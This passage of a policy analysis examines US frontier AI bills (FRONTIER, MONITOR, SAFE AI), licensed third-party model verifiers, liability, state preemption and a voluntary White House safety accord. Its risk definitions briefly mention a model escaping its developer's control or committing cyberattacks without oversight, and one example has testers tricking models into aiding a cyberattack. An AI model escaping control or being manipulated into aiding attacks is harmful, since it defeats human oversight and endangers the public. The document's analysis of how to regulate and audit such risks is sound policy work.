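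The bill's system is closer to a regulatory market than to a standards committee, since the government sets the goal and licenses competing private bodies to work out the methods. Andrew Freedman of Fathom praised the bill for this reason in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. An IVO could replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress. But it can lose its licence for departing from its plan in an important way, so its ability to update tests depends on how freely the plan allows it to change its methods.

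### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary's regulations must list findings that require revocation. An IVO would lose its licence if a change compromised its independence from the AI industry, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified failed to meet the bill's benchmark for acceptable risk. It would also lose its licence for important inaccuracies in its plan or breaches of its duties.

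An IVO can keep its licence after a client's model fails if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives the IVO good reason to report problems in writing, but also to list every conceivable weakness. A report with 200 warnings would protect the IVO better than a shorter one, but an official reading it might miss the few that matter.

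The developer still chooses its IVO, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. The bill bars the annual auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. It does not repeat that ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and could apparently ask a different IVO to do it. This resembles the repeat measurements that helped in Gujarat. If the Under Secretary repeated a randomly chosen fifth of all assessments, an IVO that skipped difficult tests would run a real risk of being caught. Repeating assessments only after an accident would deter IVOs much less.

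### Is the benchmark precise enough?

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives someone help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

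The benchmark for acceptable risk is much vaguer. A developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year but could cause a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of this at 1% a year calculates an expected annual loss of $10 billion and passes the model. Another IVO that puts the chance at 10% calculates a loss of $100 billion and fails it. Nobody has enough experience of such events to show which estimate is right, so the Under Secretary would struggle to prove that the first IVO had been too lenient.

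The benefits are just as uncertain. An IVO could count only what customers pay for the model, or it could add the value of cures the model might help find. The bill does not specify whether to compare the model with no AI or with a safer model that does nearly the same work. If the safer model provides $48 billion of the $50 billion in benefits, the riskier one adds only $2 billion, and even the more optimistic IVO should fail it.

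The benchmark also sets no upper limit on danger. With benefits of $500 billion a year, the model in the example could pass with a 49% annual chance of killing 100,000 people, a risk few people would call acceptable.

It can also excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. In the optimistic IVO's calculation, a $100 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But the model already passes without it, and under the bill the IVO would recommend only the changes "necessary to achieve" the benchmark. Ordinary negligence law is stricter here, because a jury can find a developer careless for skipping an inexpensive precaution no matter how useful its product is.

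The Under Secretary could fix much of this by issuing regulations that specify which tests every IVO must run, which benefits it must count and what chance of catastrophe is too high. Without such regulations, the benchmark is too imprecise to enforce against IVOs, and the Under Secretary would probably revoke licences on grounds that are easier to prove, such as a hidden payment or a test the IVO promised but never ran.

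Failing the benchmark may not have much effect on the developer either, because the bill does not directly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations or keep a failing model off the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers, who have a strong incentive to release risky systems, would be the first to decide whether the benefits justify the danger. The Secretary can intervene when the danger is imminent, but a model can be unacceptably risky even when it is not. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap. Commenting on the June draft, Bullock had warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that stretch general powers in this way, and argued that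 Congress should write the duty into the statute.

### The effect of an assessment in court

A favourable assessment gives the developer no legal protection under the July bill. The bill creates no affirmative defence or presumption of reasonable care, and it leaves in force state laws that apply to everyone, such as negligence law. A court would probably treat the assessment as one piece of evidence among others, which is how California's SB 813 treats audits.

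The assessment could also help an injured person. If a developer rejected a safeguard that an IVO had recommended and the predicted harm then happened, the developer could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. This gives the developer a reason to follow the recommendation even if the statute does not require it.

The bill does protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The claimant must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. An IVO that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's guidance cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct. Someone who lost only property has no claim against the IVO, even if it lied in its report.

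There is a reasonable case for some protection. A small evaluation company could not pay for a $10 billion disaster and might be unable to buy insurance against one, so few organisations would apply for a licence. But the bill removes liability even for ordinary carelessness. A cap on damages would have left evaluators some financial reason to be thorough. Patients with PIP breast implants needed to sue the certifier because the manufacturer was insolvent, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt even a very large AI developer.

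### The dispute over state law

The July bill narrowed preemption to three subjects but made it permanent. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing related to those risks, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. California's SB 813 would probably survive because it places no duties on developers.

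Supporters want one national set of rules. Bullock also argued that a federal agency can design a complicated auditing system far better than a state can. The Illinois law, for example, gives no agency explicit power to explain what its auditing standards require. By his reasoning, it is worth giving up a state law for a stronger federal one on the same subject.

The narrower clause won some support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced, though he still saw flaws.

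ARI objected that the bill would displace state laws before its own requirements took effect. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, state laws on the three subjects would lose force that day. The Under Secretary would have until late August to set up incident reporting and write the rules for IVOs, and large developers would not need a safety plan or an annual audit until March 2028. Even if the first IVO got its licence as soon as the rules were ready, the largest developers could wait until late August 2028 to hire one. For a year or more, developers would have fewer binding duties than before the bill passed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

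ARI also feared that courts would apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers from everyday harm. The wording gives some grounds for this fear, because although most of the clause concerns catastrophic risks, the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and mentions any important failure of a safeguard. A state law requiring developers to report failures of a medical chatbot's safeguards might therefore be unenforceable.

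The deeper disagreement is about the long-term effects of preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, according to ArcaMax. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a weak federal system might stay unchanged for years while states were unable to act. This concern is stronger for the July bill because the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years.

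### Trahan's revision and two rival bills

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws. The bill still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards.

The change addresses the main objection to the July version, but Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new one. Trahan has said she is still talking to him. He had spent months seeking a Democratic partner for preemption, so dropping it probably made the bill less attractive to him. With Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, Trahan may need his support less than she did in July, although the President would still have to sign the bill.

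Hashim and colleagues compare the revision with two other proposals that give the government more power. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
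|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models or developers | Private IVOs | Private IVOs | Private IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main federal control over release | Emergency orders | Power to block dangerous models | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden on three subjects | Kept | Kept | Kept |
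| Party support | Both parties | No Republican cosponsor so far | Democratic sponsor | Both parties, with one Republican |

The MONITOR Act requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so the model stays off the market while approval is delayed or in doubt. The July FRONTIER bill lets the developer release the model unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger in time. If an IVO overlooks a danger, the model may be released under either system. If the IVO cannot decide, the government can withhold approval under the MONITOR Act, whereas the FRONTIER bill leaves the choice to the developer.

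The SAFE AI draft is the most statutory of the three because the government would set the safety standards and test the models, so developers could not choose a lenient verifier. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, in contrast to SB 813's original liability shield. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow.

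The draft's success would depend on the government hiring people who can test frontier models as well as the companies can, and on those people staying independent while working inside the companies every day. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR reported in November, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times in that time, a 32-fold increase. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but officials would have to use them before the new testing system was in place.

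### The voluntary accord

While Congress debated these bills, the White House negotiated directly with the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson announced an agreement with AI executives on voluntary standards. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the response.

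The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines that its AI task force had agreed with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

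The accord's timetable is much faster than that of any of the bills. An auditor could start work in January 2027, well over a year before the July FRONTIER bill could have forced a developer to hire an IVO. The accord is faster because it leaves out most of what takes time, including a licensing system, a definition of independence and an agreed set of tests.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the missing definitions are a serious gap. The accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a company or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Her point is sound, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements.

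The order of the deadlines makes that conflict more likely. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor may be asked to help write the standards and would later be judging its own work. A company could avoid this by using one firm for advice and another for the audit, but the accord does not appear to require it.

### Standards that each company sets for itself

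A minimum internal standard is a rule that a company writes for itself and can update quickly, like the safety frameworks that developers write under the European code. An independent panel might need weeks to learn about a new danger and months to revise its standard.

But an auditor who checks a company against its own standard can report only whether the company kept the promises it chose to make. Suppose testers can trick each of two developers' models into helping with a cyberattack once in every 500 attempts. The first developer's standard allows one success in 1,000, so it must delay release and improve its safeguards, while the second can release immediately because its standard allows one in 100. Both auditors can truthfully report full compliance. The stricter developer loses customers to its rival and has a reason to relax its standard before the next release.

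An independent panel would set one limit for both developers, so neither could gain by choosing a weaker rule, and outsiders could compare the results. If the panel published its drafts, as the chairs of the European code of practice did, and explained its changes, the public could also see when a limit became weaker. A company that loosens an internal standard does not have to tell anyone unless a law or its own promises require it. The panel would still need enough access to the companies to set a sensible limit, and any mistake it made could affect everyone at once.

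The board committees are only a partial substitute. Their members may be independent of the company's managers, but as directors they owe their main legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and none of them represents people outside the company who are harmed by a cyberattack.

The July FRONTIER bill falls between these arrangements. Each developer would write its own plan, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plan, and an IVO could report that the developer's thresholds were too weak. Under the accord, nobody outside a company has a clear right to reject the company's standard.

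Internal standards may still matter in a lawsuit. A company that broke its own rule would have to explain why to a jury, and a claimant could point to a competitor's stricter rule. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following a weak standard would not settle the case in the company's favour, even if all six signatories had adopted it.
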